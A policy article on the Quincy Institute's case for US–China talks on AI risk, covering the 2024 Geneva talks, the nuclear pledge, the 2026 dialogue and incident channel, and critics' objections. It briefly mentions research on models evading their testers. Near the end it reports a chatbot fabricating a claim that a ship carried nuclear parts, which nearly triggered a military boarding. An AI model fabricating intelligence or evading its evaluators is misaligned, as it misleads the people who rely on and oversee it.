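# The Quincy Institute's case for US–China talks on reducing AI risk

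## The Quincy Institute and the official US–China talks on AI

The Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft is a foreign-policy think tank in Washington. A group that included the historian Andrew Bacevich and the Iran specialist Trita Parsi founded it in 2019, with early funding from George Soros's Open Society Foundations and the Charles Koch Foundation, which usually back opposite sides of American politics. It is named after John Quincy Adams, who said in 1821, as secretary of state, that America "goes not abroad, in search of monsters to destroy". Quincy is part of the restraint school of US foreign policy, whose supporters want fewer military commitments and more diplomacy. They generally favour trade and contact with other countries, so most of them reject the label "isolationist". The institute's online magazine, *Responsible Statecraft*, publishes articles by outside contributors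 as well as staff, so they don't necessarily represent Quincy's position.

Three Quincy Institute scholars have written on AI and China. Jake Werner, a historian of modern China, directs the East Asia program. Michael Swaine, a senior research fellow in that program, spent many years at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, where he helped run a long project with Chinese partners on preventing military crises. Denis Simon, a non-resident fellow, studies Chinese science and technology policy and was formerly executive vice chancellor of Duke Kunshan University, a joint American–Chinese campus near Shanghai. All three want Washington and Beijing to talk about the dangers of AI, but the official record of such talks is short.

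### Kinds of talks

Official talks, which diplomats call Track I, are meetings between officials acting for their governments. What a delegate says there counts as the government's view, so delegates tend to stay close to positions their governments have approved.

Track II talks bring together scholars, former officials and other experts, who speak for themselves. Their ideas may reach governments but do not bind them. A retired general can suggest a proposal that a serving one could not, see how the other side responds, and brief former colleagues afterward. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a Track II dialogue on AI and national security in 2019, four years before their governments agreed to hold official talks on AI.

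Either kind of talk may produce confidence-building measures, such as notification, a hotline or a shared definition. These make each side's conduct easier to understand and lower the risk of an accidental clash, but they need not reduce anyone's weapons. The best-known Cold War example is the Washington–Moscow hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to encode, transmit and translate, and Khrushchev had his final offer read out on Radio Moscow to save time. In June 1963 the two governments signed a memorandum setting up a direct teletype link. It carried text rather than voice because officials worried that leaders talking off the cuff would misunderstand each other.

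The link proved useful four years later, during the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, Washington sent carrier aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell Moscow why. The Soviet navy had ships nearby and might otherwise have misunderstood the aircraft's purpose.

### From Woodside to Geneva

The official AI talks began with a meeting between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping in November 2023 at Woodside, south of San Francisco. Both leaders affirmed that government experts from the two countries should meet to address the risks of advanced AI systems, according to *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024). The experts' meeting took six months to arrange. Just before it, the White House described its purpose modestly, as an exchange of views on how each government understood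 those risks and sought to deal with them.

The delegations held a one-day, closed-door meeting in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two officials led the American side. Tarun Chhabra was the senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign-policy staff, and Seth Center was the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. Yang Tao, who headed the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side.

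The American delegation came from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department. China sent officials from more institutions. Watson listed the ministries of foreign affairs, of science and technology, and of industry and information technology; the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning; the Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet; and the Communist Party's central foreign affairs office. She listed no defence ministry for either side.

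The two governments issued no joint statement. Each published its own summary the next day, and the summaries shared mainly diplomatic courtesies. Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said that the two sides had exchanged perspectives on AI safety and risk management. She said the United States had stressed that AI systems must be safe, secure and trustworthy for countries to enjoy their benefits, and had "raised concerns over the misuse of AI, including by the PRC". Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*, noted that she did not say what misuse she meant.

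In a summary that Yang's department posted on social media, China called the exchange in-depth, professional and constructive, and agreed that AI poses risks as well as opportunities. It also said it had objected sternly to American "restrictions and pressure" on its AI sector. Keaten and Chan reported that China had long objected to US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to the country, and that Biden had signed an order in August 2023 limiting American investment in Chinese AI. They also reported that Beijing wanted the United Nations to take a leading part in governing AI.

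Watson's statement affirmed the need to keep lines of communication open. Even so, no second round followed before Biden left office in January 2025.

### The nuclear pledge

The two governments reached their only substantive agreement of this period when Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, during the annual summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). According to the White House summary, the two leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also stressed the need to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. The Chinese summary included the nuclear point too.

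The pledge appears in the two governments' accounts of a conversation, and there is no signed text. It does not define "human control" or give either country a way to check on the other.

The United States had already made the commitment in the Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use. Britain and France made the same commitment that year. On 2 May 2024, less than two weeks before the Geneva talks, Paul Dean, an arms-control official at the State Department, publicly urged China and Russia to make a matching statement.

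In September 2024, South Korea hosted the second summit on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, in Seoul. About sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding "Blueprint for Action", which included a call for human control and involvement in decisions on using nuclear weapons. China attended but declined to endorse it, although it had supported a vaguer document at the first summit, in The Hague, the year before. In November 2024, Xi accepted much the same principle at a bilateral meeting in Lima.

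Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, was cautious about the statement's importance when he briefed reporters. He presented it as a statement from both leaders that later work could build on, after a long period in which the two large nuclear powers had agreed on very little in this field. He did not suggest that either country had been about to hand its nuclear decisions to a machine, or that the statement changed how either one made them.

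### The dialogue of 2026

The next step came under a different American president, when Donald Trump made a state visit to Beijing in May 2026. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the two countries agreed there to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, leaving the details for later. The following week, Stanford's DigiChina project assembled a forum of specialists, *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, which referred to the "uncertain promise" of the new channels for consultation and looked ahead to the leaders' next meeting, in September.

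According to Asia Times, Reuters first reported on 21 July that a US–China dialogue on AI was planned, and by September the risks of frontier models (the most capable AI systems) and the protection of intellectual property were likely to top the summit agenda. Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race, especially after China had formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai in July. When a reporter asked on 7 September about talks in the coming weeks, the Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said only that the two sides were in communication on AI, according to Shao and Feng (2026), in *外交部：中美双方就AI问题保持着沟通*.

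Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, took charge of much of this work, which ran through the trade negotiations. In 2024 the National Security Council and the two foreign ministries had led it. On Sunday 20 September 2026 Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York, where officials discussed creating a communication channel for AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Four days later China's commerce ministry announced that the two countries had held their "first dialogue" on AI. They had already discussed AI in Geneva, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) makes clear that the ministry meant the first dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism. It took place during an eighth round of economic talks that had just ended in the United States.

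Xi was by then in Washington on a state visit, which ran from 23 to 25 September and produced two decisions on AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) called the first a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", for exchanging views on risks and benefits. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the agreement is not limited to systems far beyond human ability, the usual technical meaning of the term. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) called the same body a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The next exchange was due "by November 2026" according to the White House and in November according to Xinhua.

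The second decision was to set up an incident channel, a standing line through which one government can report a dangerous AI event to the other or ask about one. The leaders also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, which ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported as a separate item. Trump did not offer new regulation along with the channel, saying he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A few days after the visit, the Chinese foreign ministry said it was willing to continue exchanges through the new dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

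Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, gave some indication of what the November round might discuss. People on the Chinese negotiating side told it that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* first said that the two sides would have to settle what counts as a major risk and which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control. It then turned to rules for reporting incidents, which would cover which events a government must report, how quickly, what information it must share, and what happens if it fails to do so. The account also wanted other countries to have a voice in the discussion.

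Bessent set out the American expectations on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also wanted either government to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident involving its models. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* pointed out that no public statement had covered the staffing of the channel or the procedure after an alert.

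Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". If his account is accurate, the agreement goes well beyond the nuclear pledge, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The claim rests on Bessent's account, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. China's published summary, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no agreement on military use. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

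The two countries continued to compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Bessent told CNBC that the rivalry would not affect the understanding on military AI.

It is unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary of 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as due that month, and neither the Reuters nor the Xinhua account of Shenzhen mentions a session. No report of one had appeared by early December. The only confirmed exchange dedicated to AI in 2026 is therefore the September one, held within the trade talks, and there is no public sign yet that the incident channel is working. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year in mid-December,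 at the G20 summit in Miami.

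## What Quincy scholars argue and propose

Quincy's scholars discussed AI most directly at an online panel on 11 May 2026, two days before Trump was due in Beijing. The Quincy Institute's *Trump Returns to Beijing* (2026) is an uncorrected transcript of the panel. Simon answered the questions on AI, while Werner talked about American attitudes to China in general and Swaine mostly about Taiwan and the US war with Iran.

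### Why Simon objects to the word "race"

Kelley Vlahos, the editor of *Responsible Statecraft*, asked Simon whether the two countries were in an AI race or could work together. He answered that "race" is probably the wrong word because AI, unlike the Boston Marathon, has no agreed finish line. The measures of who is ahead also keep changing. A country could have the best models, for example, and still trail in how many of its factories use them.

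Simon added that countries besides the US and China are competing in AI. Middle Eastern countries have plentiful electricity, new universities and an influx of skilled people, and Chinese developers have shown that building capable AI need not cost billions of dollars. He thought the technology might well spread. An agreement between Washington and Beijing would not bind the newcomers, but the prospect of more of them gives both governments a reason to reach one soon.

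Simon also thought that the United States wants to push the frontier of AI, while China cares more about getting the technology into use quickly. He considered these aims complementary in many ways. If he is right, one country's gain need not be the other's loss. That matters more to the case for talks than the lack of a finish line does, since arms races have no finish line either.

He concluded that the two countries had little chance of developing AI together. He wanted them to manage its use and effects to avoid a catastrophe, and he thought it realistic for them to start discussing some kind of shared regime.

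Simon was speaking from Beijing, where he teaches at Tsinghua University's Schwarzman College. He said he had been to at least four large workshops and conferences on AI in the previous two or three months, and had found strong Chinese interest in a joint mechanism. Some people told him it might take a small AI accident to bring the two governments together. His account is useful first-hand evidence of what Chinese experts think, though experts at a conference are not negotiating for their government.

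### Werner on "incompatible" interests

At the panel, Werner addressed the US–China relationship as a whole. He said the American foreign-policy establishment decided around 2018 and 2019, during Trump's first trade war, that China was the main rival and that US strategy should focus on restricting its power. He gave the recent example of a resolution from Senators Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Pete Ricketts, a Republican, which he read as a warning to Trump not to do anything constructive in Beijing.

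Werner thinks this view leads to the conflict it is supposed to guard against. If American leaders believe the two countries cannot both succeed, they will treat anything China wants as bad for the United States. They will see cooperation as a concession even where both would benefit, and blocking China as the only sensible policy. Werner calls this a zero-sum framework. He believes its starting assumption is false, because both countries owe their power to the way the global system works and would suffer if it broke down. He gave economic stability, pandemics, mass migration and climate change as examples of shared interests.

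Werner (2024) had already described how the spiral works in *A Program for Progressive China Policy*, a paper for the American left that Quincy published with two progressive groups. Each government takes steps that it considers defensive, the other sees them as a threat and responds, and the response seems to confirm the original fear. In technology, American leaders worry that Chinese companies will dominate the industries of the future, while Chinese leaders worry that American supremacy endangers their security. Werner proposed arms control talks and more confidence-building measures, though he had conventional and nuclear forces in mind. He expected these only to buy time for larger reforms, chiefly to the world economy, that he thinks could remove the causes of the rivalry.

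The emphasis on shared interests is common at Quincy. At a November 2023 conference recorded in the Quincy Institute's *East Meets West* (2023), Bacevich, then chairman of Quincy's board, said that relations with China should begin with a search for common interests, such as avoiding a great-power war and addressing climate change. He said that Quincy stood for restraint and consistent dialogue, combined with some wariness, but did not claim to have a detailed plan.

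Werner applied the argument to AI in the spring of 2025, while in Beijing for a dialogue between the Carter Center and a Chinese research institute. Dang (2025), in *Quincy researcher*, reports that he called it "very important" for the United States and China to work together on AI's potential problems and stressed the need for a global framework to reduce threats to humanity and employment. The article is a few paragraphs introducing a video. The remark about a framework is the reporter's paraphrase, and there are no details about who would run the framework or what it would require. The article appeared in China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper with an obvious interest in publicizing Americans who call for cooperation.

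### Spadaccini's reaction to Geneva

Hadley Spadaccini, who had a background in the AI and analytics industry, was an intern in Quincy's East Asia program when the two governments met in Geneva in May 2024. She responded to the meeting in *Why the US and China Should Work Together on AI*, published in Inkstick, an independent online magazine about war and security. The article deals with the official talks more directly than most writing by people at Quincy, but it is an intern's work in an outside publication and has no institutional authority.

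She welcomed the meeting as a first sign of cooperation and a step towards global rules for AI. She argued largely from American self-interest. She cited a 2023 study from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, which found that American and Chinese researchers collaborated on AI far more than those of any other two countries. She argued that because the two research communities were so closely connected, action against Chinese AI would also slow American AI. She also cited Andrew Ng, who founded Google Brain and was later chief scientist at the Chinese company Baidu, for the view that America is good at inventing AI and China is good at bringing it to market quickly. Simon made a very similar point two years later.

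Spadaccini saw three obstacles. The first was zero-sum thinking, which she traced to the belief in both capitals that AI is essential to military strength, economic competitiveness and influence abroad. Fear of intellectual property theft made it worse on the American side, though she considered that fear exaggerated. Copying an algorithm is easier than training a model, which takes thousands of advanced processors that Chinese companies could not easily buy.

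The second obstacle was the lack of rules that both countries had written and accepted. Such rules are hard to write because it is hard to define which AI is "sensitive". A general language model may seem harmless until someone uses it to flood an election with disinformation. Spadaccini hoped the Geneva process would produce an agreed definition. More than two years later, the governments had still not publicly agreed on what counts as a major AI risk.

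The remaining obstacle she identified was that people in the two countries had too few ways to work together. She warned of "empty talk", writing that the talks would come to nothing unless the governments found ways to build trust. She suggested that China could adopt data privacy laws that were friendlier to business, and said that restrictions on technologies relevant to AI should end. She also said that both governments should set up programmes through which companies and universities could do AI research together and invest in it.

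Spadaccini judged the talks by whether commercial and scientific relations improved alongside them. By that standard, Geneva achieved very little, since the United States kept its restrictions and later added to them. Her conditions did not cover the dialogue itself, and she did not ask for a second round, a fixed agenda or a hotline.

### Military uses and a regular process

Vlahos asked Simon what Trump and Xi might agree on, or at least signal, in Beijing. Simon said military uses of AI were the most important area, because people in both countries fear that someone will use the technology maliciously. He did not name any type of weapon or military decision to negotiate over, or suggest how either country could check on the other.

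He said the two governments should first get used to meeting and then work towards agreements, because the difficult issues will get worse if nobody discusses them.

Earlier in the panel, Werner had explained why regular meetings matter. Before most presidential summits, lower-level officials would meet several times to work out what the leaders could announce and draft a joint statement. He said that Trump's first administration dismantled this network of contacts, that Biden's barely revived it, and that there had been little preparation for the 2026 summit. He hoped the leaders would restore regular exchanges in May so that officials could prepare proper agreements for later in the year, when up to three more meetings were possible. Werner was talking about relations generally, and Simon referred back to his point when he turned to AI.

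Events have since partly followed this order. The first American plan after Beijing had a different subject from Simon's. Semafor reported that Bessent wanted to discuss best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. The governments then agreed on a dialogue in September, and according to Bessent, the leaders reached an understanding about military decisions in November. There is no evidence that Quincy played any part in these developments.

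Simon also wanted to raise the existing Track II discussions of AI to a higher level, which he said many scientists in both countries would welcome. He did not say which discussions he meant or which of their ideas the governments should take up. Spadaccini wrote that American and Chinese participants in earlier Track II dialogues had generally accepted that AI should conform to international law, have human oversight and not control the use of nuclear weapons. Much the same principle on nuclear weapons later became official policy in the nuclear pledge, but it is hard to say whether the unofficial talks led to this, as the United States had adopted the principle for itself in 2022.

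Swaine has also recommended unofficial talks, but his proposals in 2023 and 2026 concerned military crises rather than AI. In Responsible Statecraft's *The lost opportunity of the Biden-Xi meeting*, published in November 2023, he wrote that such talks could help break a deadlock over crises, above all over Taiwan, in which Washington wanted to discuss how to manage a crisis and Beijing how to prevent one. He called for a crisis dialogue with one channel for national strategy and another for the armed forces. At the 2026 panel, he again called for restoring crisis communication, with Taiwan in mind.

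A year before the nuclear pledge made in Lima in November 2024, Responsible Statecraft's *Why this Biden-Xi Summit won't be good enough* mentioned reports that the two leaders might announce limits on AI in drones and in nuclear command and control when they met at Woodside. They announced no such limits. The article called the summit "an unmitigated good" but argued that dialogue could not stabilise relations for long without compromise on the military competition behind the tensions. There is no known response by a Quincy scholar to the Lima pledge, and no known detailed Quincy list of confidence-building measures for AI.

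### Common rules and the United Nations

Spadaccini wanted the two countries to adopt "mutually binding regulations and ethical standards". The three Track II principles would presumably be a starting point for these, but she did not say who would enforce them. Simon and Werner were less specific, with Simon referring only to a regime and Werner to a framework.

Simon told the Quincy Institute panel that China would like to write AI rules through the United Nations, and that two Chinese participants in a recent congressional hearing led by Senator Bernie Sanders had favoured that route. He thought the UN was a bad place to start because Americans are so suspicious of it, and he preferred that Trump and Xi have a reasonable conversation first. He didn't argue that the UN would write poor rules or that China was wrong to want other countries involved, and he had just said that AI was more than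 a US–China issue.

Werner called for a global framework and Simon for a bilateral start. These positions differ but don't contradict each other, since an agreement between Washington and Beijing could later become the basis for a wider one. Simon has suggested something similar for scientific norms.

### Restrictions on AI technology

Spadaccini's call to abandon restrictions on AI-related technology is the boldest of these proposals and one of the vaguest. She did not say whether she meant all export controls on chips or only some, or whether she also wanted to lift the limits on American investment. Her proposal is also hard to reconcile with her argument about theft. She played down the danger of stolen algorithms because Chinese companies lacked the advanced processors to use them, but they lacked those processors in large part because of export controls.

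Werner shares her dislike of exclusion but proposes a more cautious alternative. In *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, a policy note published on the day of the panel, he writes that Washington used to restrict dealings with China only after trying to reduce the risks in other ways, but now goes straight to restrictions. He would keep national security safeguards and use them to make contact possible. The note is about trade and investment, especially in batteries and electric cars, and he does not say which controls on AI chips he would lift.

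### Smart openness

Simon has worked out the same idea in much more detail for scientific research. He and Caroline Wagner, who studies international scientific collaboration, call their system "smart openness". Simon and Wagner (2025), in *U.S.–China Scientific Collaboration at a Crossroads*, start from the decline in papers with both American and Chinese authors, from about 55,000 in 2017 to about 45,000 in 2022. Joint work fell much more steeply in sensitive fields, dropping by more than half over a decade in advanced neural network applications. They argue that the United States is losing sight of Chinese advances just as China has become the largest producer of scientific papers.

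Simon and Wagner build on the US–China Science and Technology Agreement, which the two governments signed in 1979 and renewed in December 2024, weeks before Biden left office. It formally covers only cooperation between government agencies, but it has long influenced how universities and companies cooperate. Earlier versions endorsed cooperation in broad language. According to Simon and Wagner, the new one requires each country to give the other's researchers comparable access to facilities and data. It also provides for data management plans and government review of projects, and commits both countries to set up a binding way to resolve disputes. When the State Department signed the renewal, it said the agreement covered only basic research and would not help develop critical and emerging technologies, a category that includes AI. Simon and Wagner are therefore applying the agreement's method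 to AI more than relying on its terms.

Quincy scholars propose that US agencies sort fields of research into three lists and revise the lists every year. A field can appear on more than one list, as AI does.

| List | Rule | AI examples | Other examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Allow by default | AI ethics | Earthquake science, climate observation |
| Amber | Allow with safeguards | General optimisation algorithms; trial-and-error training for autonomous vehicles and machines | Robotics with military uses |
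| Red | Prohibit | Targeting applications | Hypersonic weapons, advanced cryptography |

An American researcher would enter a planned project in a secure registry, listing the participants, funding, expected results and data arrangements. After the university checked the project, a federal agency would automatically approve projects rated green, send amber ones to an expert panel and reject red ones. A project could not draw on its grant without a registry number. Amber projects would face export-control screening and limits on access to their code, and independent reviewers would have about two weeks to flag sensitive details before publication. A yearly review could loosen or tighten the rules.

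This is far more specific than anything Quincy's scholars have suggested for official AI talks, but it covers only research partnerships, so it would not constrain either country's armed forces or an AI company working alone. The examples also don't make clear where some safety research belongs. For instance, a study of how models evade their testers has much the same purpose as AI ethics research, but its results could help someone build a more evasive model.

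Simon and Wagner connect the scheme to AI safety through norm-setting. They argue that somebody will write the rules for AI safety, and that the United States will have less influence over them if it stays away. The two countries could try out norms under the science agreement and then take them to larger bodies, such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development or UNESCO. When China proposes a new institution, as it did in 2025 with a World AI Cooperation Organization, they say Washington should make a counter-proposal or help shape it instead of boycotting it. They also want joint panels of officials and experts, a format known as Track 1.5, to settle disputes over visas or access to data. These panels would handle research disputes, unlike the incident channel the two governments agreed on in 2026.

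Simon and Wagner are much closer to current American policy on chips than Spadaccini is. They suggest cutting-edge semiconductor design and chipmaking as candidates for the red list, and would tie all three lists to existing US export controls.

Simon told the Quincy Institute panel that the agreement underlying the scheme was more or less dormant and had brought no new money. He said that American universities had become reluctant to work with Chinese partners, and that Chinese researchers worried the United States would refuse them visas or turn them back on arrival. He was also concerned about who would do this work in future, since he put the number of American students in China at about 2,000, down from about 15,000 in 2011–12.

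## Objections to the talks and the evidence on them

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject most of what Quincy's scholars hope the talks will lead to. Michaela Dodge is a research scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, a think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They think Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat. They argue that American courts would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Communist Party would let Chinese companies ignore it. They add that China is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, so a rule that slowed everyone down would help it catch up.

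Dodge and Hochberg's best argument is that an agreement on AI would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, and under a 1987 treaty the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them under each other's inspection. With AI, inspectors would have much less to count. Dodge and Hochberg point out that the same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign, with no change that an inspector could see. They would rather deny China the inputs to AI, such as chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people.

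That policy also has enforcement problems, as they admit. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Their argument is a serious problem for Spadaccini's "mutually binding regulations" and for any regime of the kind Simon mentioned that limited what each country could build. It is weaker against an incident channel, which wouldn't limit what either country builds and so leaves much less to cheat on.

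Other critics want narrower talks. Scott Singer, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, proposed in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that the two governments compare how they test models for the most extreme risks. He would include red-teaming methods, which testers use to try to make a model misbehave, but exclude specialist knowledge in fields like biology and techniques for extracting sensitive data from a model.

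In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, a Brookings commentary, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that government experts meet regularly to exchange methods for dealing with a short list of dangers: cyberattacks, errors that could cripple critical infrastructure, and help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They do not want a negotiation, and neither country would do anything in exchange for action by the other. Export controls, China's preference for open-source models and Chinese access to American models would stay off the agenda.

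This avoids the problem of cheating because the governments make no promises they could break. But it also couldn't stop anyone from releasing a dangerous model; at most, it could help each government recognise one.

### Safety or chips

Singer blames the failure in Geneva on mismatched delegations. He writes that the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while China sent foreign-policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander describe the delegations similarly.

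The official list of participants only partly supports the critics, since China also sent officials from its technical ministries, and policy officials led the American team. The delegations may have differed more in their instructions than in their expertise. China did use the meeting to object to American restrictions.

Ryan Hass, a former White House official now at Brookings, has a simpler explanation. In the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026), he called the meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared", and said the two sides had arrived with different expectations of the agenda. If he is right, better preparation could fix the problem, but if Beijing mainly wanted chips, preparation would only reveal the disagreement sooner.

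Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, suspects that China sees Washington's wish to talk as a chance to win concessions that would help it close the gap in AI, according to the online magazine Domino Theory. He would hold the talks anyway, but tighten export controls at the same time. Anthropic made a similar proposal, and Paul Triolo, a technology analyst, replied that publicly treating Chinese progress as illicit would make technical talks harder.

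China has kept coming to the talks so far. The day after the September talks in New York, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides had not discussed chip controls. Xi met Trump in Shenzhen three days after Washington tightened the controls again. This is some evidence against the idea that Beijing will only talk about AI if chips are on offer.

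This evidence isn't conclusive, because China had other reasons to attend. The AI discussion in September was part of trade talks, and the year's earlier summits had produced a framework for cutting tariffs on $30 billion of goods and an extension of the trade truce to January 2027 (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A full round devoted to AI, in which China had nothing else to gain, would be a better test.

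A remark by Bessent could also give Chinese officials reason to doubt that Washington wanted to talk only about safety. He said in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race, according to Gonzalez (2026) in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*.

If McGuire is right about what Beijing wants, Spadaccini's proposal to drop restrictions on AI technology looks weak, because it would give Beijing what it wants and get nothing specific in return. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider loosening the controls in exchange for a safety pact, since they had not stopped China from building powerful AI. Singer rejects any such "chips for safety" deal.

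It is also unclear how much China would concede in exchange for the chips. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips it could buy with a licence, because it was building its own supply. Beijing might still concede a good deal for the more advanced chips that remain off limits.

### Distillation and the aims of Chinese developers

Distillation has weakened Spadaccini's argument that a stolen algorithm is of little use without advanced processors. In distillation, a developer puts many questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. The developer gets some of the benefit of the rival's much more expensive training without needing the rival's code. It still needs chips, but fewer than it would need to reach the same level alone.

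Distillation became a diplomatic dispute in 2026. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes the shock in Silicon Valley when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model nearly as capable as the best American ones. Washington argued over whether Chinese companies had distilled American models, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. On 8 September, three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of distillation, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (Wang Zhiyuan, 2026), an article on the Chinese site Huxiu. China still attended the talks later that month.

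Dodge and Hochberg say that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, "almost certainly" trained on the outputs of Western models. They give no source for this claim, and they disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their paper that contains it. Accusations alone also can't show how much of a Chinese model's ability comes from distillation. But theft, or the fear of it, is clearly no longer a minor issue between the two governments.

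Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor that a dialogue would probably involve intellectual property theft. But distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, only requires access to those answers, and a company can get that as an ordinary customer or through an intermediary. Cancelling a meeting of officials would not prevent distillation, which weakens it as a reason for refusing to talk.

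Kimi K3 also bears on Simon's claim that the United States wants to push the frontier while China wants to put AI to use. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, draws a similar contrast in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). He notes that Chinese policy concentrates on applications and that China's strategy documents do not use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that can learn and reason across many fields.

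Chinese developers are less restrained about AGI. Xiao reports that Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, and Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, have both recently discussed it in public, emphasizing long-term development and safety testing. The performance gap between Chinese and American models had also narrowed. Wang cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the best Chinese model 39 points behind the best American one on a site where users vote between two models' answers. With that gap, the American model would win about 55% of the time. Such votes measure what users like more than how well a model does difficult work, but they don't suggest that China has given up on building frontier models.

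Simon's contrast therefore describes Chinese government policy better than it describes China's leading laboratories. This makes the two countries' aims less complementary than he suggested, but it also gives them more shared dangers to discuss. Singer says that Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme risks, and that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, found its results similar to his company's.

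### What the nuclear pledge leaves open

The 2024 pledge covers the decision to use nuclear weapons. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, is more worried about what happens before that decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, Shanahan (2025) describes a president's choice as the end of a long process involving sensors, intelligence reports, communications and advice. If a country plans to launch its missiles before incoming ones land, the whole process may take minutes.

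AI could be used at many of these points without breaking the pledge. A model might misread radar data, and a second system might treat the result as confirmed. An officer under pressure might then trust the machine too much, a tendency called automation bias. The president would still make the decision, but would base it on false information and might not know that AI had helped produce it. Shanahan thinks AI's use in systems next to the nuclear ones is "all but certain".

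China's side of the pledge is particularly hard to interpret. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, finds China's definition of "human control" unclear. A Chinese white paper from November 2025 returned to an older, broader phrase, human control over "relevant weapon systems", without explicitly mentioning nuclear ones. Saalman also finds signs of AI in Chinese early-warning platforms and in equipment for American nuclear forces. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thinks a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic and wants the two countries to agree on red lines instead.

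An incident in spring 2026 shows why advice matters as much as the final order. Wang cites a CNN report, based on four sources, that an analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report saying the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was unaware of the matter.

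If CNN's sources are right, people ordered that operation and a person stopped it, so it would have complied throughout with the understanding on military AI that Bessent described in November.

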